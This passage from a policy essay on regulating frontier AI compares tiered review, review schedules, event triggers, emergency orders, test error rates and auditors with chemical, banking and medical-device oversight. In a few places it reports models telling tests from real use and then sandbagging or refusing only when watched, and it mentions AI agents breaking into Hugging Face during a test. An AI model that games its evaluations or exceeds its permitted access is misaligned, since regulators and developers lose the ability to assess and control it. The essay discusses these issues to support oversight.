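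Mini's price needs checking because an attacker can try again after a failure. Suppose the large model gives working help with a particular attack in 20 percent of attempts and Mini does so in 5 percent, with each attempt independent. An attacker who can afford three attempts with the large model has a 49 percent chance of at least one success. If Mini is half the price, the same budget buys six attempts and a 26 percent chance. If Mini were a tenth of the price, the budget would buy 30 attempts and a 79 percent chance. Mini can use the lighter route at half the price, but it probably couldn't at a tenth, even with the same benchmark scores. The Code lists scalability among its sources of risk, so Larkspur would have to consider the effect of price.

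The second release fails because Larkspur can no longer assume that the same weights carry the same risk. Mini would still score 48 on a question-and-answer benchmark, but a model that could once describe how to break into a server can now attempt it. The Code treats a model with different tools as a different version, and Samwald and colleagues give "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require a new report. Larkspur would have to finish the full assessment and update the report before selling the tools. It would also need outside evaluators, at least for cyberattack and loss of control. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

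Larkspur could have avoided some of this by testing the large model with the same tools at the start. If that version had passed, Larkspur could have compared Mini with tools to it, and Mini might have qualified. METR's sample plan has developers run quick tests before giving a model new tools, which would at least have warned Larkspur that the chatbot assessment no longer applied.

### Simplified compliance for smaller companies

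The Code also lets small and medium-sized enterprises and slightly larger "small mid-caps" give less detail in their model reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk where a larger company would set up a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring a model after release. They must still assess the risk and keep it acceptable.

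Few small companies can afford to train a model above the EU's compute threshold, so these provisions may seldom apply. But those that can may still cause harm. The EU usually defines a medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A start-up with 60 researchers, billions in funding and no sales could meet that definition while training a frontier model. California's revenue test has the same gap, although under the EU rules the start-up would still owe the AI Office a plan and a report.

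Allowing small companies simpler oversight is easy to defend, since a company of 60 people may not need a board committee. Allowing them a thinner report is riskier, because a small company's model may need just as much evidence as a large company's. The phrase "to the extent necessary" gives officials some basis for asking for more evidence.

### Whether lighter filings save effort for dangerous ones

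Critics of lighter filings can fairly argue that company size and similarity to an older model are poor guides to danger. A model's danger has much less to do with how many people its developer employs. Size works better for banks and chemicals, because a larger bank usually does more damage when it fails and a larger tank holds more poison. But it can mislead even for banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and didn't have to file a plan under the joint rule. When it collapsed in March 2023, the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

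Similarity is a better guide than size because it at least concerns the model. But the Code's test relies on benchmarks, and METR's warning that scores don't map clearly onto real-world harm applies here too. The comparison also assumes the first assessment was right. If testers underestimated the large model's risks, the assessment of a smaller one could repeat the mistake, and the smaller model could reach the market without outside evaluation.

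One argument for shorter and less frequent filings is that low-risk filings take time away from high-risk ones. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic training three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once. If the company can show that Opus, the strongest, is safe and applies similar protections to the others, it can put most of its effort into Opus. Without this provision, it might have to divide its best testers among the three models and examine each less thoroughly.

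Lighter reviews could save a regulator a lot of staff time. In the earlier staffing estimate, seven teams of six specialists did 40 reviews a year, at 12 person-months each. Suppose half of those reviews concern cheaper versions of assessed models, and a lighter review takes 3 person-months. If the regulator kept all 42 people, it could spend about 22 person-months on each of the other 20 reviews, nearly twice as much as before. To check whether developers were using the lighter route properly, it could also pick four of the 20 lighter reviews at random and do them in full. It would then still have about 19 person-months for each full review.

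I think this reply works for similar models, as long as they lose the lighter treatment when their use changes, for example because of new tools or much lower prices. It is weaker for small companies, because so few of them are at the frontier that reading their full reports would take regulators little work.

The reply also depends on the regulator keeping its staff. Mondaq's commentary on the bank letters describes a "backdrop of reduced supervisory resources". A government that cuts filings may also cut reviewers. If the AI regulator in this example dropped from seven teams to five, it could still handle the same 40 reviews, but it would have little extra time for the dangerous models.

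## Keeping tiers and plans current when capabilities change quickly

Tiers, approved plans and simplified filings all depend on risk judgments that may stop being true. Officials in the American chemical programme, CFATS, did not review some of those judgments for a decade. If an AI regulator waited that long, its tiers would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

### A decade without revision

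The Department of Homeland Security published its list of 322 chemicals in November 2007 and had not revised it by June 2017, as GAO noted in its audit of the template route. A site that held only unlisted chemicals didn't have to report, however dangerous they were. Leaving the list unchanged may have done little damage, since the properties of chemicals like chlorine don't change.

In May 2009 the department issued guidance to help sites meet the 18 performance standards, including the one on cybersecurity, and to help inspectors judge the results. The department said to expect periodic updates, but in May 2020 GAO reported that officials had not reviewed or updated the guidance in more than ten years and had no process for doing so. Two of the five trade associations GAO interviewed thought the guidance had become less relevant to their larger members, which had adopted newer standards.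 One of them thought smaller companies probably still found it useful, so the companies that relied on it most may also have been the least able to notice its gaps.

The department could change both documents without Congress because the list was an appendix to a regulation and the guidance wasn't binding. But officials had no deadline for reviewing them again. After the audit, the agency running the programme adopted a schedule of immediate notices about new threats, quarterly updates, and longer-term reviews of the main guidance. The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023, so there was little time to see whether the schedule worked.

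### The pace of AI

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long tasks take skilled people. METR (2026) calculated in January that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. Counting only from 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months when requiring models to succeed 80 percent of the time.

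METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

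AI capabilities may be improving faster than before. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

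OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are closer to a measure of danger. The company first treated a launch as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model 208 days later, on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. By 27 October OpenAI had released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ordinary subscribers and developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

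A regulator that reviewed OpenAI every January would have found no model at High in 2026 and would find at least three at Critical in 2027. The third is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to vetted security customers. It helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, including 588 previously unknown ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a regulator that adopted this scale could no longer use it to distinguish a specialist hacking model from a cheap one that also processes invoices.

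### How often to review

If a measure doubles every D months and officials review it every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between reviews. A measure that doubles every four months would double three times between yearly reviews, an eightfold increase.

| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly reviews | Growth between yearly reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 165 days | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
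| 131 days | 1.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | 2 times | 17 times |

Suppose the upper tier starts at tasks that would take a person 40 hours, and in January a developer's best model can manage 20-hour tasks. If that length doubles every four months, the developer reaches the boundary in May. A yearly review the following January would find its best model managing 160-hour tasks, four times the boundary, eight months after the developer crossed it.

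A regulator can also start by deciding how much capability growth it is willing to miss between reviews. If it will accept growth by a factor of k, the longest safe interval is D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the interval is four months if the regulator will accept a doubling, or about ten weeks if it will accept only a 50 percent increase.

The estimates of task length are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. To allow for both growth and error, a regulator that reviewed every four months would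 need a safety margin of 4.6 (2 for growth times 2.3 for error). It would have to treat models as upper-tier starting at about 9 hours instead of 40, which would probably include many that didn't belong there.

The smooth curve also describes the leading models as a group. A single developer's models improve in jumps, when it finishes a new one, and a released model improves only if someone retrains it or connects it to better tools. A fixed review date could therefore fall the week before a large jump.

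Task length is a proxy for capability and doesn't measure harm. A model that can do 80-hour tasks isn't eight times as dangerous as one that can do 10-hour tasks. The extra ability may be in maintaining databases, while a much smaller gain in virology could be more dangerous. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure also overstates practical ability. He cites OpenAI data showing that, from June to October, the length of real research tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a yearly review would miss less than the table suggests. But OpenAI's cyber ratings went up two levels in seven months, so the case for faster review doesn't depend on METR's curve.

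### Reviews triggered by events

An event trigger starts a review when something happens, whatever the date. CFATS had one for new sites, which had 60 days to report after acquiring a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. For AI, a regulator could use five:

| Event | What officials look at again | How a company could avoid the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run above a set size | Security, planned tests and conditions for stopping | Split the run or count the computing power narrowly |
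| A test result near a threshold | The model's tier and its safeguards | Test less thoroughly |
| A new tool, wider access or a much lower price | Any conclusion that assumed the old use | Call it a routine product change |
| A serious incident | The protection that failed, and other models that rely on it | Define "serious" narrowly |
| A jump in automated AI research | Internal use, human oversight and the date of the next review | Say nothing, since outsiders can't see it |

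The second trigger works best if doubt is enough to start a review. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra and paused some of its work on the model. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. A rule that required confirmation would have let the paused work continue until then.

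Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised California's SB 53, addresses the last trigger in its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The reports would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of output that a person examines. This would give officials some warning that their other review dates were too far apart. Published tests couldn't warn them as early, because the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased.

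Event triggers depend heavily on the company to report the event, since it usually learns of it first. The fertiliser depot in West, Texas, never made its required report, and officials had no other trigger to alert them. Regulators can't rely on independent testers to catch what companies don't report, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models. So a regime still needs a fixed review date for companies that report nothing, and penalties for companies that fail to make a required report.

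### Approvals and templates that expire

An approval without an end date stays in force until an official finds time to reopen it. If the approval has an end date, the company has to return to the regulator when it expires. Templates could also have an end date, after which companies could not use them for new filings. The incident-reporting page of an AI template might last three years, while a list of accepted tests might need replacing within months.

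When approvals expire, the regulator can't postpone the work of renewing them. If the approvals of all 2,947 high-risk chemical sites had expired every year, officials working at 85 approvals a month would have needed 35 months to renew them. Expiry is feasible for frontier AI because there are few plans. At the 12 person-months per plan assumed earlier, renewing five developers' plans every four months would take 180 person-months a year, or 15 full-time specialists. If officials reviewed each plan in full once a year and spent 3 person-months on the changed parts at each of the other two renewals, the work would take seven or eight specialists.

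The law also has to specify what happens if an approval expires before the regulator finishes its review. Shutting down a product because an official missed a deadline would be unfair to the company and its customers, but extending the approval indefinitely would defeat the purpose of expiry. A compromise would let the company continue existing services for, say, 60 days but not release a new model under the old approval.

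Putting an end date on the whole law is riskier. When the CFATS chemical programme expired, GAO closed five of its six recommendations from the cybersecurity audit as no longer valid, including those on inspectors' training and staffing. ARI's regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of each part during the later years and a GAO audit before the end should help Congress decide, but not if it fails to vote, as happened with CFATS.

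### Changes agreed in advance

A regulator can avoid some repeat reviews by approving future changes along with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical device software. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans may want to retrain it as more scans become available. A significant change would normally need a new FDA review. Under a 2022 law, the maker can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device.

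The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI divides such a plan into three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without another submission if it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed criteria. The device's intended use must stay the same.

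Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, might propose something similar for its chatbot:

> We plan to retrain the model on newer computer code up to four times before the next full review. We will not add tools or new groups of users, or cut the price by more than half. We will repeat all cyberattack and biology tests on each version, and neither score may be more than 2 points above that of the last fully reviewed version. If a version fails, we will not release it, and we will tell the regulator within four business days and apply for a full review.

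Every version has to stay within 2 points of the fully reviewed one, so four small increases can't add up to a large one. The limits on tools, users and price stop Larkspur from changing how the model is used while its scores stay the same.

Agreements of this kind work less well for AI models than for medical devices. The FDA knows what a tumour detector is for and can count the tumours it misses. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and training can give it abilities that its developer didn't plan. Officials would also rely on tests that may miss those abilities, a problem the next section discusses. These agreements therefore suit minor updates. Even a carefully written one shouldn't cover a new flagship model, or the kind of change that turned Larkspur Mini from a chatbot into an agent with internet access.

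### Standards that the regulator can change

If a law contains the exact threshold, only the legislature can correct it. Lawmakers can instead put the general duty in the statute and let the regulator set the figures. ARI's proposal would require each developer's safety plan to meet minimum federal standards, which the regulator would update on a fixed cycle using companies' practices, government technical analysis, independent research and examiners' findings. The regulator would also review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. The statute would list five kinds of risk that plans must cover, and officials could add to the list but not remove anything from it.

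Under CFATS, the department had the power to update but didn't use it, so an AI statute should also set the dates for updates. ARI's blueprint doesn't specify the length of its cycle, which matters a lot because a four-month doubling time produces a 64-fold increase over two years.

An agency is unlikely to write and consult on binding standards every four months, but it could put lasting principles in the standards, such as a requirement to test a model with the tools real users will have, and put figures and test methods in guidance that it updates every quarter. The chemical programme's late schedule of notices, updates and long-term reviews used the same division.

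Flexible standards also create uncertainty, because a new administration could weaken them without asking Congress. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This rule is reasonable in principle, but nobody can measure the margin for most AI risks, so courts would have trouble deciding whether the regulator had lowered it. The rule could also make it hard to undo a requirement that was too strict from the start.

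### Emergency powers

Some dangers will appear between reviews, in forms that no standard anticipated. For these, ARI would let named senior officials order a developer to halt development, internal use or release, add specific protections, or withdraw a model already in service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

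Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government must persuade a judge before it can block anything. Acting before a judge rules makes sense when a model is attacking other computers or copying itself, because a delay of a few days could let it do much more damage. But it also means officials could shut down a widely used product for three days on weak evidence. Repeated orders would be worse, so a law should forbid officials to issue a second one on the same facts.

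The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Under ARI's procedure, officials would have had to go to court by June 15 or let the order lapse, so developers would benefit from such a law too.

ARI expects emergency orders to be rare, because each safety plan would have to state the conditions for stopping. In its fictional example, a company's tests place a new model just below the company's own cyber threshold. Government testers get more out of the model and find that it is above the threshold. The company's plan then requires it to stop using the model internally, so officials don't need an emergency order.

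### Certainty for developers and work for officials

Developers could fairly object that constant re-tiering would make releases impossible to plan, because a company might spend months preparing a model for one tier and then find it in another. They could also fairly object that it would overwhelm the regulator.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the technology, and no procedure can remove it. OpenAI had to change its own plans for Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical abilities. A regulator can at least make its own part predictable by publishing the events that start a review and setting deadlines for each step. In ARI's worked example, the company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government testers then have 30 days, and can get more time only by giving a reason in writing. If they find a problem, the company has seven days to respond with a plan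 to fix it. When the minimum standards change, the company has 60 days to revise its safety plan.

These deadlines still have drawbacks. The example requires one evaluation before internal use and another before public release. If each took 30 days, the two would take up about half of a four-month doubling time. Companies would also lose the assurance that an approved plan covers their next product, and that loss is probably unavoidable.

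The regulator can reduce needless tier changes by setting a lower threshold for moving down than for moving up. If a model moves up at 40 hours but down only below 20, it won't change tier each time someone corrects a human completion time by a few percent. Officials can also review only what changed. A new web-browsing tool is a reason to re-examine safeguards against cyberattack, but not the company's record-keeping rules.

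The objection about workload is harder to answer. In ARI's example, each company has a permanent team of 10 to 12 examiners, and the fictional company is the twelfth in the regime. Twelve teams would need 120 to 144 people, not counting the specialists who test models. That is about three times the earlier estimate of 42 specialists for 40 full reviews a year. A regulator with fewer people could place permanent teams only at companies with top-tier models and use event triggers for the rest. Quarterly risk reports, which Mitch and colleagues include in their mandatory security regime, would help it decide where to send people next.

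### Changes that could lower a tier

Companies need a way to move to a lower tier, or they gain nothing from making a model less dangerous. Chemical sites could leave CFATS, the US chemical security program, by giving up their listed chemicals. An AI developer could similarly retire a model, disconnect it from the internet, or limit it to a few vetted customers, but it couldn't take back model weights it had already published.

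Better measurement can also lower a tier. GAO reported in 2018 that the chemical programme's revised scoring method incorporated most of the findings of a peer review. The new method let one of the two template sites leave the programme without having to become safer. If better tests showed that an AI model had seemed skilled at hacking because it had seen the answers in training, its tier should fall too.

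Stronger defences are a third possible reason. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on well-defended systems, so the same model could stop meeting it as those systems improve. The company has already sent Linux maintainers proposed patches for 304 critical findings. But fixing known flaws alone is not enough, because a model that found them can probably find others. The developer should have to repeat the test against the improved systems and show that the model now fails.

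A company's tier shouldn't drop when a rival releases an equally dangerous model, because the danger is still there. It also shouldn't drop after a year without an incident, which is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. New safeguards should help a company get permission to release a model but, like the fences at chemical sites, they shouldn't reduce how closely officials check its plan.

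Moving a company to a lower tier can be slower than moving it to a higher one. The company should apply, supply the evidence, and stay in the higher tier until officials decide. Officials should also check whether the danger has been reduced or only moved elsewhere. An AI developer could transfer its most capable model to an affiliate, much as some chemical firms moved their stock off-site.

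## Checking plans when the regulator cannot see the risk directly

Chemical stocks are among the easiest industrial hazards to observe, yet the American chemical programme, CFATS, used wrong figures to assign some sites to tiers and missed others altogether. An AI regulator has less evidence, because it learns what a model can do mainly from tests that the developer designs, runs and reports.

### Chemical sites that filed wrong figures or nothing

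Chemical sites reported their own holdings, and for years officials accepted much of this information without verifying it. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019), a Government Accountability Office official's summary for a Senate roundtable, describes what auditors found when they checked.

Some sites that should have reported did not. In May 2014 GAO looked at state records from Texas and Alabama on ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that had exploded at West, Texas. More than 1,300 sites had told the Department of Homeland Security that they held it, but the state records listed others. Some of those were exempt, so GAO could say only that some sites may have broken the reporting rule. The department then compared its records with those of other agencies and states, and by July 2015 it had found about 1,000 more sites that should have reported. In June 2018 it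 was still working through 43 lists from 34 state governments of sites that may have failed to report.

More sites misreported their "Distance of Concern", which is roughly how far a toxic cloud could spread and still kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. Sites with toxic chemicals had to calculate this distance, and the department used it to assign tiers without verifying it. GAO redid the calculation for a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 sites that had filed since 2007 and estimated that 4,173 sites, about 11 percent of all filers, had misreported the distance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2,798 to 5,822, and GAO usually quotes the bottom of that range, "more than 2,700".

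The estimate doesn't separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones, but the department's remedy works for both. In October 2016 it stopped asking sites for the distance and instead collected the underlying data and did the modelling itself. It also went back through the old filings, identified the 158 sites that could do the most harm, and had reassessed all of them by April 2018. An AI regulator could do the same by asking for the raw test transcripts, the number of attempts and the tools the model had, and calculating the score itself.

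Sites with approved plans didn't always follow them. By April 2015 inspectors had gone back to 83 of 1,727 such sites, and nearly half of the 83 were not fully compliant. The department fined none of them, because officials found it more productive to help sites comply. That approach may have worked, since by May 2018 inspectors had made 3,553 compliance inspections and issued corrective actions to only two sites. But inspectors could also have become more lenient, which would produce the same counts. Four sites have received separate penalties since fiscal year 2015, totaling $38,691.88. Anderson lists their violations as failures to file an initial survey or an acceptable plan, and does not mention a false figure.

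The department's measure of success had a similar weakness. Until the department changed its method, it counted security measures that sites planned to install that year along with those they had installed. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it counted the safeguards promised in safety plans.

### Why a model's risk is harder to observe

Unlike the weight of a chlorine stockpile, a model's hacking score depends on which tools the testers provide, how long they let it work and how many attempts they allow. A tester who allows one attempt may record a failure where an attacker who keeps trying would succeed, as in the Larkspur Mini example.

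Skilled outside testers can't always measure the risk reliably either. In June 2026, METR said that its task-length estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A regulator that had used METR's measure to set a tier boundary would have had to assign the model to a tier without a dependable estimate.

Models may also behave differently during tests. In 2025, developers and outside researchers reported that some leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Such a model might refuse a harmful request during a test and agree to it later, or deliberately do badly on a task it could complete. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model could have recognised the test, and testers have no reliable way to rule that out.

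Timing makes these plans harder to check because most outside scrutiny comes around a model's public release. By then, employees may have used the model for months, including to build its successor. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release decision that a regulator might have reviewed.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. Chemical officials could compare their records with another agency's list, but nobody else keeps a list of what an unreleased model can do. Even an outsider who is given access may not be able to publish the best evidence, as METR found at Anthropic.

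Officials may hear about an incident long after it happens. In the Australian Medicare case, the country's public health insurance system was accessed on 18 June 2026, but nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later. An AI ability that doubles every four months would grow by about 60 percent in that time.

California's deadline of 15 days and New York's of 72 hours are much shorter, but both depend on when the developer learns of the incident. A company with poor logs may learn of it late, or never. The experts who advised California's governor in November want to cut the state's deadline to 48 hours and widen the definition of a reportable incident, according to the news outlet CalMatters. The wider definition may matter more, because the current one excludes most incidents in which nobody is hurt. A law could speed up discovery by requiring developers to search their logs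 after testing autonomous agents and by letting victims report directly to the regulator.

### How often a test puts a model in the wrong tier

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 10 percent belong in the top tier. The table compares a test that catches 70 percent of the top-tier models with one that catches 90 percent. Both tests wrongly flag 5 percent of the other models.

| Result | 70 percent detection | 90 percent detection |
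| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 30 | 10 |
| Other models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Other models cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Share of cleared models that are misplaced | 3.4 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Share of flagged models that are misplaced | 39 percent | 33 percent |

The regulator in the earlier staffing estimate reviewed 20 models a year. If two of those are dangerous, the weaker test misses a dangerous one about every 20 months, and the better test about every five years.

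Only a small share of the cleared models are misplaced here, mainly because most of the models are harmless. The share would be much larger among the leading models. If half of the models belonged in the top tier, 24 percent of those cleared by the weaker test would be misplaced, compared with 9.5 percent of those cleared by the better test.

A second test can help. Suppose another team also catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, and the regulator clears a model only if both teams do. If the two teams' errors are independent, only 9 dangerous models get through, or 1.1 percent of those cleared. That is about as many as a single test that catches 90 percent would miss, although the two tests flag 88 harmless models instead of 45. But if the second team copies the first team's methods, it will miss many of the same models. An outside evaluator should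 therefore design some of its own tests.

In practice the regulator won't know the detection rate, but it could estimate the rate by having researchers train models with a hidden dangerous skill and counting how often testers find it. If testers found the skill in 7 of 10 such models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent. Across that range, between 0.8 and 7 percent of cleared models in the original example would be misplaced, so a trial this small wouldn't show which column of the table applies.

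### Choosing the default tier

The regulator also has to decide which tier to put a cleared model in, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let L be the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model in the lower tier, and C the loss from an unnecessary full review. The weaker test clears 30 dangerous models and 855 others. Putting all of them in the top tier is worthwhile if 30 × L is more than 855 × C, or L is more than 28.5 times C. With the better test, L has to be more than 85.5 times C.

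Suppose an unnecessary full review costs $2.5 million in examiners' time and delayed sales (C), and a dangerous model in the lower tier has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage that a full review would have prevented. The expected loss (L) is then $100 million, or 40 times C. A regulator with only the weaker test should put every model in the top tier, while one with the better test can let cleared models stay in the lower tier. If the possible damage were $10 billion, neither test would be good enough to justify leaving a model in the lower tier. If delays raised the cost of an unnecessary review to $20 million, either test would be good enough in the $1 billion case.

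Some developers already assume the higher level when they can't rule it out. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and its early pause on Astra followed the same reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them.

This rule is sensible where a mistake would be much worse than the burden of the extra safeguards. But each company decides for itself how much evidence it needs to rule a danger out, and one in a hurry could settle for very little. A law could instead place the model in the upper tier until the developer shows that it belongs lower. Doing this for every model would save the regulator no work, so it could apply the rule only to models that are close to a threshold or more capable than any it has already reviewed in full, and start the rest in a lower tier.

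### Powers to demand information

A regulator with legal power to demand documents and test models doesn't need the developer's goodwill. The European Commission has these powers, but British officials don't. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in a September 2026 announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.

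Information powers largely meet the need for independence because officials choose what to ask for, and the company can't replace them with someone friendlier. Expertise is harder to secure. An official who asks for "all cyber test results" may get a summary, but one who has run such tests will know to ask for the failed attempts, the time limits and the unreleased versions of the model.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that British regulators, including the head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee they already had most of the legal powers they needed but lacked the capacity to use them. The commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 percent cut. The regulators were talking about discrimination and similar harms, which existing equality law covers. Britain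 also lacks the legal powers to regulate frontier models, so it would need both new powers and more funding.

The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is lower here than when staff work alongside a developer every day. An agency can still get into the habit of not asking questions. A law could make this habit less likely by requiring the regulator to publish how often it used its powers on each company.

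### Auditors and who chooses them

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (CalMatters, 2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. California had already begun preparing for them with its two auditing laws (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One of these laws provides for certified verification organisations, which *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as having enough technical expertise to review models objectively.

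Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an independent tester, but California's November recommendations would if the legislature approved them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state. That would go much further than Illinois's audits, which check whether a company followed its own plan. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

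Auditors have trouble staying independent if the company they examine can replace them the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as CalMatters reported in November. A commercial auditor that depended on fees from two or three developers would probably feel more pressure than METR, a nonprofit with a strong reputation. The governor's advisers suggest that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. They would also let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or technical skill.

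The evidence for assigning auditors is good, but it comes from factories. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by 80 percent, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so assignment alone might have less effect. The inspectors also had instruments for measuring smokestack emissions, whereas nobody has an instrument for measuring a model's ability to deceive its testers.

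Assigning auditors at random also gives up some expertise. A developer that chooses its own auditor might pick a lenient one, but it might also pick the one that best understands its systems. The threat to revoke an auditor's licence is weak if few organisations are qualified. With only three auditors, losing one would increase the work of the other two by half, which could make officials reluctant to act.

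### Evaluators and supervisors inside the company

An audit covers only the period when the auditor is present, so if the main danger arises while a company uses an unreleased model for its own research, someone has to watch more continuously. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside each developer, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

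Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation may have access to internal test results, as government supervisors may. But the company can withdraw the invitation or limit what the evaluators publish, while a bank examiner can demand documents that the bank would rather withhold. Embedded evaluators can bring scarce expertise, but a regulator can rely on them only if they have a legal right of access and a duty to report to officials.

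A steady flow of information matters more than physical presence. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because they look at pumps and valves, but much of bank supervision is done remotely. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Large banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Staff read these, meet managers regularly, and then choose a few subjects to investigate in depth.

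For AI, the routine reports could cover the most capable model in internal use, the computing power it uses, what it can access, and any attempts to get round its restrictions. A sudden increase would give supervisors a reason to look further even if no event had triggered a formal review. Supervising five developers with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 people. A government could afford that, but it may not find 100 suitable people willing to do the work.

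Continuous supervision also doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI supervisor could similarly record many concerns about a model while customers were already using it. A rule blocking any wider release if a finding is still open after, say, 30 days would give the company a reason to fix problems sooner.

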